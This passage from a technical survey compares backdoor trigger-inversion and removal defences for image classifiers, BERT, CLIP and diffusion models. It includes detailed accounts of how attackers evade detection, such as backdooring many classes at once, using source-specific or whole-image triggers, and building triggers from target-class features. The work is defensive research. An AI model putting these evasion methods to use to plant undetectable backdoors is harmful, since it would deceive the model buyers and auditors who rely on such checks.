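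Neural Cleanse could miss small patches as well. *TABOR* (2019) tested it on triggers of varying size, shape and position, and it often missed the backdoor and also flagged a clean model. In the original paper, by contrast, triangles and chequerboards on the traffic signs caused no trouble. Guo and colleagues attribute such misses to reconstructed triggers that are scattered and too large, and an extra penalty on size and roughness can reduce both problems. The results may also differ partly because the search has several settings that are easy to get wrong.

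Part of the problem is that the search improves the mask in small steps, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small step improves the mask even though a much smaller one exists elsewhere. Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that Neural Cleanse minimises the same loss as a search for universal adversarial perturbations, the kind of unplanted pattern that produced the aeroplane on CIFAR-10. They found that on smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor but reconstructed the trigger well when it did find it. On larger models, it usually found the backdoor but reconstructed the trigger poorly.

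In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) deliberately tested Neural Cleanse within its assumptions. They used a plain white patch covering 3.5% of the image, with an ASR above 99%, and varied only the network. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of four large networks, with 19 to 152 layers, on both CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. Neural Cleanse separated the two versions in one of the eight cases, the shallowest network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two cases and neither in the other five. The deeper the network, the more the recovered pattern looked like pictures of the target class instead of the patch.

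That seems to conflict with Lukas and Kerschbaum's success at detection on larger models. One possible reason is that their ImageNet classifier had 1,000 classes, which gives the outlier test far more clean masks for comparison than the 10 or 43 here. (Qiu and colleagues still rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.)

The two cases in which it flagged both versions show another weakness: some clean classes naturally have small masks, as did the 23 people wrongly flagged in YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues weren't worried about these false positives, because a class that a small patch can trigger is a weakness worth knowing about, and unlearning the extra triggers reduced accuracy by less than one point. That is reasonable if the defender plans to repair the model anyway, but it doesn't help a defender who has to decide whether to accuse the seller.

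The outlier test cannot work with only two classes. If their norms are 12 and 62, the median is 37, both norms are 25 away from it, and the MAD is therefore also 25. Both classes then have an anomaly index of 25/(1.4826 × 25) = 0.67. Qiu and colleagues proved that the index is 0.67 whatever the two norms are, so Neural Cleanse would pass every two-class classifier, such as a spam filter, as clean.

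A backdoor that works only on images from one source class breaks a different assumption, that the trigger works on images from every class. The search looks for a patch that works on all of them, so the mask has to grow until it no longer stands out. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) gives an example in which the real target was class 7 but Neural Cleanse flagged classes 0, 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues had foreseen the problem and proposed a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, which worked in a single test on the digits. This multiplies the running time by the number of classes, so 5.2 hours for YouTube Face would become about nine months unless a divide-and-conquer version, which they left for future work, proved practical. Searching by pairs would not necessarily help against the attack in *Watch Out!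 Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). Its backdoor works on only some images of each class, such as smiling faces, and it got past Neural Cleanse and ten other defences.

An attacker can also hide a small mask by putting backdoors in several classes, so that it is one of many small masks. If five of the ten classes in the earlier example had backdoors, the norms might be 12 for each of those five and 55, 59, 61, 64 and 70 for the rest. The median would drop to 33.5, the MAD would rise to 21.5, and each backdoored class would score 0.67. In the experiments, detection on the traffic signs became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. The method still worked with up to 3 of 10 classes for the digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face.

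Several triggers for the same target cause a milder problem, because one run finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues backdoored a traffic-sign model with nine triggers, all white squares in different positions with the same target. After three rounds of detection and unlearning, all nine had an attack success rate below 5%.

When many classes have backdoors, the outlier test fails but the inversion still works. Wang and colleagues recovered the correct trigger for every backdoored class, including in models that the test could no longer flag. They therefore suggest that a cautious defender visually inspect the recovered triggers, or unlearn all of them without relying on the test. In a traffic-sign model with a backdoor in each of its 43 classes, unlearning every recovered trigger reduced the average ASR to 2.83%.

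## How can triggers other than small patches be reconstructed?

Neural Cleanse searches for small patches. To reconstruct a trigger that is a blended picture, a warp or a colour filter, the defender has to search a larger set of input changes, which also includes more changes that make a clean model misclassify inputs. As an extreme example, covering 80% of a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign will make almost any classifier output "speed limit".

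*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured how allowing larger patches affects false alarms on 552 clean models from TrojAI. The test used ABS, a detector that picks out likely target classes from the behaviour of single neurons and then searches for a patch. The polygon triggers in the matching backdoored models covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a search for all of them had to allow patches of up to 3,200 pixels. False alarms rose steeply as the size limit increased from 400 pixels, and at 3,200 pixels ABS flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models.

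Success and small size are therefore not enough to identify a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues describe another clue from TrojAI research. A backdoored model's output often changes little around triggered inputs, which makes them easier to find by following the slope of the loss. This helps explain why inversion works, but the defender still has to decide which kinds of input change to search, and UNICORN, BTI-DBF and Isolate Trigger offer different ways to do so.

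### UNICORN: learning the space as well as the trigger

Many triggers that look complicated in pixels are simple in some other representation of the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, build this into their definition of a trigger:

T(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ p).

Here φ converts the image into another representation, φ⁻¹ converts it back, and m and p are a mask and a pattern in that representation. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same patch formula that Neural Cleanse uses. Other choices of φ cover colour filters, warps and BppAttack, whose trigger is a reduced number of colour levels.

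The defender doesn't know φ, so the search has to learn it. Two neural networks, P and Q, stand in for φ and φ⁻¹. For each class c, the search adjusts P, Q, m and p to minimise

CE(f(x̃), c), where x̃ = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ p),

subject to four constraints:

- **Invertibility:** ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ < 0.01. Translating an image and back must nearly reproduce it. Otherwise P and Q could alter every image by themselves, without any trigger.
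- **Mask size:** the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, though the change can still touch every pixel.
- **Stealth:** SSIM(x̃, x) > 0.85. SSIM scores how alike two images look, and identical images score 1. The constraint assumes an attacker who wants to avoid notice.
- **Disentanglement:** the trigger must work whatever else is in the image. A second mask picks out about 10% of the activity in the last convolutional layer. The search takes that part from a triggered image and the rest from a different clean image, and the loss for class c must stay below 0.5.

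The search adds a penalty to the loss for each constraint that x̃ currently violates and drops the penalty once x̃ satisfies it.

Disentanglement is the main protection against accidental patterns. To test the idea, Wang, Mei and colleagues took a network with a known patch backdoor, kept the part of its activity that responded to the trigger and replaced the rest with values from 100 random clean images. The network still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time. When they dropped the disentanglement constraint on another network, the average success of the recovered triggers fell from 94.25% to 64.56%. The unconstrained search may have overfitted to its few clean images, since success was measured on images it had not used. That would explain why success fell even though a search with fewer constraints should reach the target class more easily.

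UNICORN was tested against eight attacks (a patch, a blended picture, stripes, three Instagram filters, WaNet and BppAttack) on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, with ten clean images per class. On average, its recovered triggers worked on 95.60% of unseen images. On CIFAR-10, its triggers worked on more than 99% of images for both WaNet and BppAttack, compared with 61.90% and 55.83% for Neural Cleanse's triggers.

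UNICORN flags a model as backdoored if the recovered trigger for any class works on more than 90% of images. It caught 19 of 20 models with patch backdoors, all 20 with filter backdoors and 18 of 20 with WaNet backdoors, and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models. Neural Cleanse caught 19, 2 and 8 of the backdoored models, respectively. Both methods search class by class, but UNICORN took 2.7 times as long because it has two extra networks to train. The paper mentions repair as a use for recovered triggers but reports no removal experiments.

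### BTI-DBF: starting from what clean images need

A defender has clean images but no triggered ones. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, therefore first look for the features the model needs to classify clean images, and search for the backdoor in what remains. Their method, BTI-DBF, splits the network into its convolutional layers a and its final layers b, so that f(x) = b(a(x)). A mask m gives each feature in a(x) a weight between 0 and 1, and the first step adjusts m to minimise, over the clean images,

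CE(b(a(x) ⊙ m), y) − CE(b(a(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y).

The first term is low when the selected features are enough for the correct answer. The second is subtracted, so a mask scores better when the remaining features lead to wrong answers. If the model has a backdoor, the remaining features should include the ones that activate it.

The second step trains a generator G, a network that takes a clean image and returns an altered one. It minimises

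‖(a(x) − a(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(a(x) − a(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖,

with a limit on how far G(x) may move from x. The generator learns to leave the features that clean images need almost unchanged and to change the others as much as possible.

Neither formula contains a target class, so BTI-DBF searches once instead of once per class. The defender then runs the altered images through the model to see which class it predicts most often. Training took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time, and the advantage grows with the number of classes. The method can also handle backdoors with no single target, such as one that makes the model assign every image to the class after its true one.

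Xu and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, the German traffic sign dataset and 100 ImageNet classes, using clean images equal to 5% of the training data. BTI-DBF found the right target class in 94% to 100% of trials. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse found it in 16% of trials for WaNet and 18% for the input-aware attack, while UNICORN found it in 86% for WaNet but only 34% for BppAttack. Every model in this test had a backdoor, so the percentages do not measure false alarms on clean models.

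The method removes the backdoor by unlearning with the generated images and penalising differences between the features of each clean image and its altered version. It then runs the inversion again on the partly repaired model, and repeats the cycle five times. ASR ended below 9% in all 16 combinations of attack and data set, and clean accuracy fell by at most 4.2 points. Without the repetition, ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 21.54% for the patch, 31.79% for the blended trigger and 42.31% for BppAttack, compared with 1.36%, 7.92% and 5.02% after the full procedure. A defender who would rather not alter the model can instead train a second generator to undo the trigger in incoming images, which lowered clean accuracy by between 2.5 and 5.4 points.

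Later work found weaknesses in BTI-DBF. The first formula puts no limit on the mask, and *BAN* (2024) points out that a larger mask lowers the loss. If the mask fills up with ones, no features remain for the second step to change. *BAN* constrains the mask and reports that this fixes the problem. In an example from *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a patch well, but its version of a blended trigger was very different from the real one, and the input-cleaning network left the backdoor pattern largely intact. This is hard to reconcile with the ASR of about 1% that Xu and colleagues report for blended triggers after input cleaning, though the two papers may have blended in different pictures.

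*Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label attack with a dense pattern over the whole image. When BTI-DBF ran on the backdoored models, its generated images spread almost evenly over the classes, so it could not identify the target class. BTI-DBF doesn't assume a small trigger, but it does need the backdoor's features to be separable from those of clean images. Xu and colleagues, who developed BTI-DBF, tested this requirement by fine-tuning a model so that its backdoor features would also classify clean images correctly. Their unlearning still reduced the ASR to 0.78%, but the *Checkerboard* result shows that an adaptive attack designed by the defenders may not be the hardest one.

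### Isolate Trigger: moving away from the original class

Some attackers hide the trigger among the ordinary features of an image. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects attacks that evade inversion in this way or by other means. One covers the whole image with stripes, another plants several triggers, and CASSOCK is a source-specific attack that lays a coloured square over a person's features. The paper also includes the backdoor described earlier that works only on some images of each class, with a smile as the trigger. On face-recognition models, Neural Cleanse tended to produce the target person's face instead of the trigger.

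A search that pushes an image towards a class picks up that class's features. Isolate Trigger instead pushes the image away from its own class and checks which class it ends up in, so it doesn't need to loop over target classes. A generator first learns changes that make the image more typical of its own class, and the method then applies those changes in reverse. For each source class, the defender counts how often images move to each other class, then uses clustering to separate the frequent destinations from the rest. Images in backdoored classes changed label faster and more often than other images, with a gap of more than 20 percentage points by the end.

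It identifies suspicious pairs of classes but doesn't recover the trigger precisely. For that, the defender alters the image at one location i at a time, giving xᵢ, and calculates

Eᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(xᵢ)‖,

where f is the suspect model and f_s is a model the defender has trained on the clean images. Sun and colleagues expect the class's own features to give the highest values, noise the lowest, and the trigger something in between. They keep the locations with middling values and repeat the search there. Their reasoning is that attackers usually add a backdoor by brief fine-tuning after long normal training, so the model responds less strongly to the trigger than to ordinary features. It is less clear why that order would hold for a model that learned both together from poisoned data.

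The tests covered handwritten digits, German traffic signs and faces, in seven combinations of data set and attack. Isolate Trigger judged at least 96% of classes correctly and caught at least 83% of the backdoored ones. Against the stripes, Neural Cleanse caught only 10% or 11% of the backdoored classes. (Its accuracy over all traffic-sign classes was still 95%, because most classes are clean and passing them all looks good on average.)

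After unlearning with the recovered triggers, ASR was at most 2.6%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. On faces, the quick search took 0.53 seconds per image, compared with 250 for Neural Cleanse, but the refinement took 541, so it makes sense to refine only the triggers for classes that the quick search has flagged. Sun and colleagues argue that attackers cannot escape Isolate Trigger because every backdoor needs a trigger. However, they tested it only against existing attacks and mixtures of them, not against attacks designed to evade it.

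### Does a closer copy remove the backdoor better?

Sun and colleagues report that repair works better when the recovered trigger is closer to the real one. For six of their settings, they give both the average pixel difference between the two triggers and the attack success rate (ASR) after repair, and the settings rank in the same order on both. The closest copy, with a difference of 0.0026, left an ASR of 0.04%, and the worst, with a difference of 0.2897, left 2.60%.

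There are only six points, and the two worst both come from the striped trigger. A pattern that covers the whole image may be harder to reconstruct and harder to remove, without one causing the other. The pixel measure also favours small triggers. A 4×4 patch covers 16 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit image, so even a blank reconstruction would have an average difference of no more than about 0.02 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues themselves cite work in which unlearning with random images as triggers reduced ASR below 30%, provided the defender knew which class had the backdoor.

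A better test keeps the attack fixed and varies the quality of the reconstruction. Xu and colleagues come close to this on CIFAR-10 by running their method with and without the step that separates clean features. "Feature distance" measures how far apart the recovered and real triggered images are inside the network, so a lower value means a closer match.

| Attack | Feature distance, without → with | Target class found, without → with | ASR after unlearning, without → with |
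|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 8.33 → 7.81 | 68% → 100% | 35.1% → 1.4% |
| Blended | 1.53 → 1.79 | 42% → 100% | 18.6% → 7.9% |
| WaNet | 0.41 → 0.15 | 24% → 100% | 28.4% → 0.9% |
| Input-aware | 0.13 → 0.03 | 22% → 100% | 33.9% → 1.2% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 0.09 → 0.09 | 58% → 100% | 16.5% → under 5% |
| BppAttack | 10.34 → 6.38 | 44% → 98% | 84.4% → 5.0% |

Removal improved in all six cases, and so did the share of trials in which the generated images led to the right class. However, the distance stayed the same for the clean-label attack and grew for the blended one. In these tests, whether the substitute trigger activated the right backdoor predicted removal better than how closely it resembled the original.

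*BEAGLE* (2023), which splits triggered images into a clean image and a trigger, also found that a recovered trigger's resemblance to the original did not always match how well it worked. For WaNet on ImageNet, its recovered trigger had a pixel error of 0.217 and an ASR of 91%, while a rival method's had almost the same error, 0.223, but an ASR of 10%. For a BadNets patch, the rival's trigger was closer to the original than BEAGLE's but worked on only 63% of images, compared with 100% for BEAGLE's. A trigger can also work well despite being much less accurate. In Sun and colleagues' tests on CASSOCK, GangSweep's trigger was about eight times as far from the real one as Isolate Trigger's, yet it still caused 97% of images to be misclassified.

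That last figure counts any wrong answer as a success, but a fair measure of function would count only the attacker's target. Even then, a substitute trigger can produce the target through a different mechanism from the real one. When Neural Cleanse was used on the Trojan Attack models, pruning disabled the recovered trigger but left the attacker's own largely working. Comparing activity inside the network can help to spot such cases. Wang, Mei and colleagues did this on one CIFAR-10 network, where UNICORN's trigger for BppAttack worked on 95.89% of images, but its internal activity had a similarity of only 0.69 to that of the real trigger (1 would be identical in direction). For the patch, the similarity was 0.88. Researchers who know the real trigger can report the substitute's likeness to it, success at the target and internal similarity, but a buyer who doesn't know the real trigger can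 measure only the substitute's success.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A search can also recover a working trigger from a model that no attacker has touched. Liu and colleagues pasted a 25×25-pixel patch with the eye and beak of a junco, a small bird, into the corner of hummingbird photographs, and a clean ImageNet model labelled 78% of them "junco". In one of the clean TrojAI models, two classes were both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. ABS recovered a patch resembling one of the symbols, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor.

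Natural triggers are common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 normally trained models and found at least one natural trigger in each, 315 in total. In an ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The researchers also found natural triggers that were not fixed patches. One used a different pattern and position for each image. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the prediction for 90% of the test reviews.

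Tao and colleagues attribute these triggers mainly to the composition of the training data. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) traces them to strong patterns that appear with only one label, such as grass in pictures of cows. A model learns a planted trigger from poisoned data in the same way, which is why the two kinds of trigger are so hard to tell apart.

Liu and colleagues try to tell natural triggers from planted ones by checking whether the recovered trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the victim class V from the target class T. They look for the smallest set of neurons whose activity, when swapped between images of V and T, also swaps the model's labels. They then do the same for images of V with and without the recovered trigger. They judge the trigger to be natural if the two sets of neurons overlap heavily, as happened with the octagons. A planted purple polygon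 in another TrojAI model relied on mostly different neurons from those that distinguish the classes.

This check removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms, but missed backdoors rose by up to 30%. The misses matter because an attacker can build a trigger from the target class's own features. *Narcissus*, described earlier, does something similar. There is also a theoretical limit, since a planted backdoor can be impossible to distinguish from a natural feature unless the defender makes assumptions about the attack.

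Researchers disagree about how much the distinction between natural and planted triggers matters. Tao and colleagues treat both as vulnerabilities and report that retraining can remove them while lowering accuracy by less than two points. Liu and colleagues object that a model's creator shouldn't be blamed when two classes, such as two kinds of bird, look alike. They also found natural triggers harder to remove than planted ones, which makes sense if the classes really are similar.

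Isolate Trigger repairs injected and natural backdoors without distinguishing between them. On clean models, it recovered patterns with success rates of 81.42% for digits, 73.66% for traffic signs and 90.48% for faces, and unlearning cut all three rates below 0.3%. Other natural triggers in the same models may have survived. The face pattern would have passed the 90% threshold that UNICORN uses to call a model backdoored.

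## Which later pipelines cover image, image–text and image-generation models?

UNICORN and BTI-DBF search for a wider range of triggers than Neural Cleanse, but both work on image classifiers with a fixed list of classes. An image–text model can compare a picture with any sentence a user types, and an image generator returns a picture instead of a label, so a defender cannot simply run one search per class. Four pipelines from 2024 to 2026 differ mainly in how they find the attacker's target. Expose Before You Defend works on classifiers and identifies the target class before it searches for a trigger. InverTune and CLIP-Inspector defend CLIP, and DIFFDEFEND defends image generators.

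### Expose Before You Defend: destroying the normal behaviour first

An attacker wants a classifier to stay as accurate as before on ordinary images, so the backdoor should interfere with normal classification as little as possible. *Expose Before You Defend* (EBYD; Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this separation between the backdoor and normal classification. It destroys the model's ability to classify ordinary images, then runs other defences on the resulting "exposed model".

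Their preferred way to expose a backdoor is "clean unlearning". (It has little in common with unlearning as defined earlier, since it uses no trigger and removes the good behaviour.) The defender takes 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and runs training in reverse, so that each step raises the cross-entropy loss on those images. The process stops when clean accuracy is down to 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes, or when the loss passes 40. (The printed formula maximises the distance between the loss and 40, which would push a small loss down instead of up. This account follows the paper's description of the procedure.)

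After this treatment, the road-sign classifier could no longer tell a stop sign from a speed-limit sign, but the sticker should still activate the backdoor. Li and colleagues also found that an exposed model tends to output the attacker's target class even without the trigger. The defender can therefore find the target class by running clean images through the model and counting its predictions.

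They also tried three alternatives to clean unlearning for exposing the backdoor: training on random labels, pruning neurons, and perturbing the weights to raise the loss on clean images. They scored each method by averaging ASR and clean accuracy over the exposure process and computing (ASR − clean accuracy)/ASR. A model with an ASR of 98% and a clean accuracy of 10% would score 0.90. Over ten attacks, clean unlearning averaged 0.92, weight perturbation 0.88, random labels 0.76 and pruning 0.64. Weight perturbation scored higher than clean unlearning on four of the ten attacks, but a defender couldn't use the score to choose between methods, because computing it requires the real trigger.

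When the target class is known, Neural Cleanse can search for a patch for that class alone. On exposed models, its detection rate was 100% for all ten attacks. On the original models, it ranged from 10% to 90%, averaging 52% (the paper reports 68%, which doesn't match its row of figures). Li and colleagues also suggest treating the exposed target label as a sign of a backdoor. That is risky because a model that always predicts one class scores exactly 10% on CIFAR-10, so a clean model might also end up predicting one class.

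For sample detection, the paper uses STRIP, which lays other images over an input and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become. On exposed models, the average AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.91, though it was only 0.83 for WaNet. The paper's method section takes high uncertainty as the sign of a trigger, but its results section takes low uncertainty as the sign. A defender who followed the wrong rule would reject clean inputs and accept triggered ones.

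The defender removes the backdoor by pruning neurons. Each neuron's output is multiplied by a factor that starts at 1, and the defender adjusts these factors between 0 and 1 until the exposed model classifies clean images well again. Neurons whose factors drop the most are probably backdoor neurons, and the defender prunes as many of them as possible without losing too much clean accuracy. This left an average ASR of 1.37% over the ten image attacks and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. The same pruning without the exposure step left an average ASR of 7.53%.

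Exposure helped simpler methods even more. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, the average ASR was 38.29% for the original models and 6.88% for the exposed ones. Li and colleagues think fine-tuning has to rebuild the lost accuracy and reuses the backdoor neurons to do so. One removal method still failed on an exposed model, where a trigger that includes adversarial noise kept an ASR of 94.57%.

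The image attacks use a wide range of triggers, including patches, blended pictures, a style filter, warps and triggers that vary by input. But the poisoning rates were 8% to 10%, and all the attacks changed the labels, including two originally designed as clean-label attacks. The paper shows recovered triggers only as example pictures, so it is hard to tell how much inversion benefits from exposure.

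The results for text are much weaker. Li and colleagues tested removal on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, against six attacks that insert rare words, insert a sentence or change the sentence structure. After removal, the average ASR on the four data sets ranged from 16.98% to 24.09%. Some of that is ordinary error, since a two-class model with 90% accuracy misclassifies about one text in ten anyway. On IMDB film reviews, the ASR was 23.12% after plain fine-tuning and 21.93% after EBYD, so exposure added very little. An attack that poisons the model layer by layer still worked on 41.47% of brief film reviews.

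Neural Cleanse combined detection, trigger inversion and removal five years before EBYD, though the EBYD paper describes its own pipeline as the first to do so. EBYD is new in using the same exposed model for every step after exposure, so a failed exposure would affect all of those steps.

### InverTune: finding a target when there is no list of classes

CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that turns texts into vectors of the same length. Training brings the vectors of matching images and texts close together. To classify a photograph, a user compares its vector with those of texts such as "a photo of a mushroom" and "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest. An attacker can choose any text as the target.

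*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the weights of a CLIP model and some clean images, but doesn't know the attacker's target. In the main tests, the attacker fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 image–caption pairs. In 0.3% of the pairs, the image carried a trigger and the caption was about mushrooms.

The defender first computes a universal adversarial perturbation: one faint pattern that moves almost any image away from its correct text and towards whichever wrong text is easiest to reach. In a backdoored model, the attacker has made one text unusually easy to reach, so many of the wrong answers end up there. The defender picks the class y whose share of the predictions grows most when the pattern is added:

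target = the y with the largest P_adv(y) − P_clean(y).

BadCLIP, which optimises a patch specifically for CLIP, was the strongest attack in the tests. With this attack, the pattern raised the number of "mushroom" predictions from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000 images. The margin was much smaller for other attacks. With WaNet, "mushroom" gained 26.38 percentage points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gained 25.99.

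Sun and colleagues also give a proof that such a pattern leads to the attacker's target. They assume that the trigger moves every image's vector in roughly the same direction, close to the target text, and that this direction is the quickest way to make an image resemble a wrong text. These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, so the measured shifts are better evidence than the proof.

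Next comes trigger inversion, with the same mask m and pattern as in Neural Cleanse but a different loss:

5·L_align + 0.5·L_emb + L_sim + 0.01·‖m‖₁.

L_align is low when the altered image matches the target text much better than it matches the other texts. L_emb is the distance between the vectors of the original and altered images, and L_sim is 1 − SSIM, so both keep the change small. The last term penalises a large mask. The recovered triggers had an ASR between 75.58% and 90.81%, 4 to 9 points below the real triggers. Those recovered for patch attacks appeared in the right corner of the image, and those for the other attacks were irregular patterns that still activated the backdoor.

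The method appears to be sensitive to these weights, although the paper describes their sensitivity as low. For the blended attack, raising the last weight from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the recovered trigger's success rate from 90.21% to 20.02%. A defender who tested the recovered trigger would notice this failure.

The last step changes as few neurons as possible. The defender compares average activity on clean and triggered images and selects the layers where the difference is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all layers. In the standard CLIP model, only the last of four stages qualified. Within the selected layers, a clustering algorithm divides the neurons into two groups by how strongly they react to the trigger, and the defender trains only the more reactive group. The training loss penalises differences between clean and triggered activity, and changes in how well clean images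 match their texts. This step takes 200 training steps on a single batch of 64 images. The whole pipeline uses 50,000 images and runs in about two hours on one graphics card.

After the repair, ASR on ImageNet was at most 1.02% for all six attacks. For BadCLIP it fell from 98.36% to 0.49%, while the best of the four other defences left it at 17.78%. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points for five of the attacks (from 58.32% to 55.25% for BadCLIP) and rose for the sixth. The comparison slightly favours InverTune, because it used clean images from the ImageNet training set while the other defences used captioned web images. However, InverTune also left the lowest ASR for five of the six attacks when the task was to find captions for MSCOCO photographs.

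Two of the experiments test the links between the steps. In one, Sun and colleagues skipped inversion and used the universal perturbation for the repair instead. The ASR for BadCLIP was then 54.33%, compared with 0.49% with inversion. Perturbations aimed directly at "mushroom" did somewhat better, at 33.42%. The removal method was the same each time, so this is good evidence that inversion contributed most of the improvement.

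The other experiment tested the later steps with the wrong target. With "agaric", the ASR was still only 0.97%, but it was 49.38% with "maillot", the third-ranked class, and 78.88% with "bee", chosen at random. An error in the first step can therefore ruin the repair. The search also covers only the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The paper argues that a target outside the list will usually have a similar class on it, such as "agaric" for "mushroom". That may be true of animals and household objects, but an attacker could choose a company or a person as the target.

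When the attacker planted four backdoors, one round of tuning left three of them with an ASR above 20%, and a second round brought all four to 2.34% or less. Against two adaptive attacks designed to make the trigger harder to invert, the recovered triggers worked on 95.77% and 63.51% of images, and the repair still cut ASR to 0.13% or less. Both attacks targeted the inversion loss, so it is less clear what would happen if an attacker spread the wrong answers from the first step over several classes.

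InverTune does not determine whether a model contains a backdoor. When it was run on a clean CLIP model, the leading class changed from run to run, the recovered triggers worked on less than 0.2% of images, and the repair lowered accuracy by less than one point. Sun and colleagues suggest that this difference between clean and backdoored models could be used to detect backdoors.

### CLIP-Inspector: auditing a model that someone else has tuned

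Some organisations pay a provider to adapt CLIP to their own classes. The provider can do this with little computation through prompt tuning, which leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network. For each image, this network produces a few vectors that go into the text encoder with the class names. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider who hides a backdoor in this network. The trigger barely affects the image's vector but shifts the vectors of the class names, so a defender who inspects only the encoders will find nothing.

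The main attack here trains the small network together with a faint pattern over the whole image. It is also called BadCLIP, but it is not the BadCLIP attack in the InverTune tests.

The customer knows the class names, so the defender can go back to one search per class. For each candidate class c, CLIP-Inspector looks for a pattern δ that minimises

loss(δ) = −average of [s_c(x + δ) − highest s_k(x + δ) for any other class k],

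where s_k is the similarity between the image and the text for class k. No pixel may change by more than 4/255. The images x are 1,000 unlabelled photographs from outside the model's classes, and one pass over them (32 steps) is enough. This works because the backdoor also affects images unlike those the provider trained on. With 100 photographs, the average success of the recovered BadCLIP triggers dropped from about 95% to 60%.

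A backdoored class should have a trigger that works often and a low loss. The score for each class is

S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c),

where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean for all candidate classes. The method standardises these scores once more and flags the model if the highest is at least 2. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 50 would exceed 2 in about two-thirds of clean models. In practice, it flagged only one of ten, but Jindal and colleagues sensibly recommend setting the threshold with some known clean and backdoored models.

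CLIP-Inspector was tested on 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten data sets. The attacks were BadCLIP, a blended trigger, WaNet and SIBA, which changes a small number of pixels slightly. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse. It missed two backdoored models and flagged one clean one, all on data sets whose classes are hard to tell apart. In a small test with three patterns, it also detected backdoors in CLIP's image encoder. Each search took under an hour and covered at most 50 candidate classes, and the researchers made sure these included the real target. Checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes could therefore take up to 20 hours.

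Removal is optional and takes a few steps of unlearning with the recovered pattern on labelled images from the customer's task. For BadCLIP, this cut ASR from 98.48% to 7.61%, while accuracy fell from 81.76% to 81.35%.

Over five attacks, including an adaptive one, repair reduced the average ASR from 84.4% to 6.1%. The controls make this result more convincing because they reduced ASR much less. Training on clean images alone left it at 64.6%, unlearning with random noise left it at 52.7%, and unlearning with the pattern recovered for a wrong class left it at 47.0%. The defender therefore needs the pattern for the right class, much as InverTune needs the right target. SIBA is the exception, since training on clean images alone reduced its ASR to 8.3%.

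In the adaptive attack, the provider trains the model to respond to the exact trigger but to classify images correctly when they carry a slightly altered version of it. This should make the trigger harder to find by search, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 99% to about 64%. Jindal and colleagues count eight of the ten backdoored models as detected. They exclude one because its recovered trigger worked on less than half of the images. By that rule, they should also exclude a second model, whose recovered trigger worked on 31.54%, which leaves seven.

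### DIFFDEFEND: following a shift from step to step

A diffusion model generates an image from random noise by removing a little noise at each of many steps, typically 1,000. *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* (2026) presents DIFFDEFEND, a defence against attacks that add a trigger pattern τ to the starting noise. The trigger makes the model produce one image chosen by the attacker, while noise without it still produces ordinary images.

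Steps count down from T, where the noise is strongest, to 0, the finished image. Adding the trigger shifts the average of the noise at step t by λ_t·τ, where λ_t is the strength of the trigger at that step. The backdoor works only if the shift survives each step, so the attacker's training has to make the denoising network M pass it on:

average of M(ε + λ_t·τ, t) ≈ λ_{t−1}·τ.

Here ε is ordinary random noise, for which the network's average output is about zero. Trigger inversion means finding a τ that satisfies this equation.

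ELIJAH, an earlier pipeline for diffusion models, uses the shift only at step T. DIFFDEFEND searches for one τ that fits several steps, so the randomness of a single step should matter less. The defender adds the recovered τ to fresh noise and generates a set of images. These should be nearly identical if the model is backdoored and varied if it is clean. The detector combines a measure of this uniformity with total variation, the amount by which neighbouring pixels differ. Defenders who have known clean and backdoored models can train a classifier on the two measures, and others can use fixed thresholds.

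To remove the backdoor, the defender trains the suspect model so that its output on triggered noise matches that of a clean reference model. A second loss term preserves normal image generation. Neither term requires real images, which helps when the training data is private, but the defender still has to find a clean reference model.

*A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* reports nearly 100% detection accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero after removal across three types of diffusion model and 13 samplers (procedures for running the denoising steps). FID, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, changed by less than 0.05.

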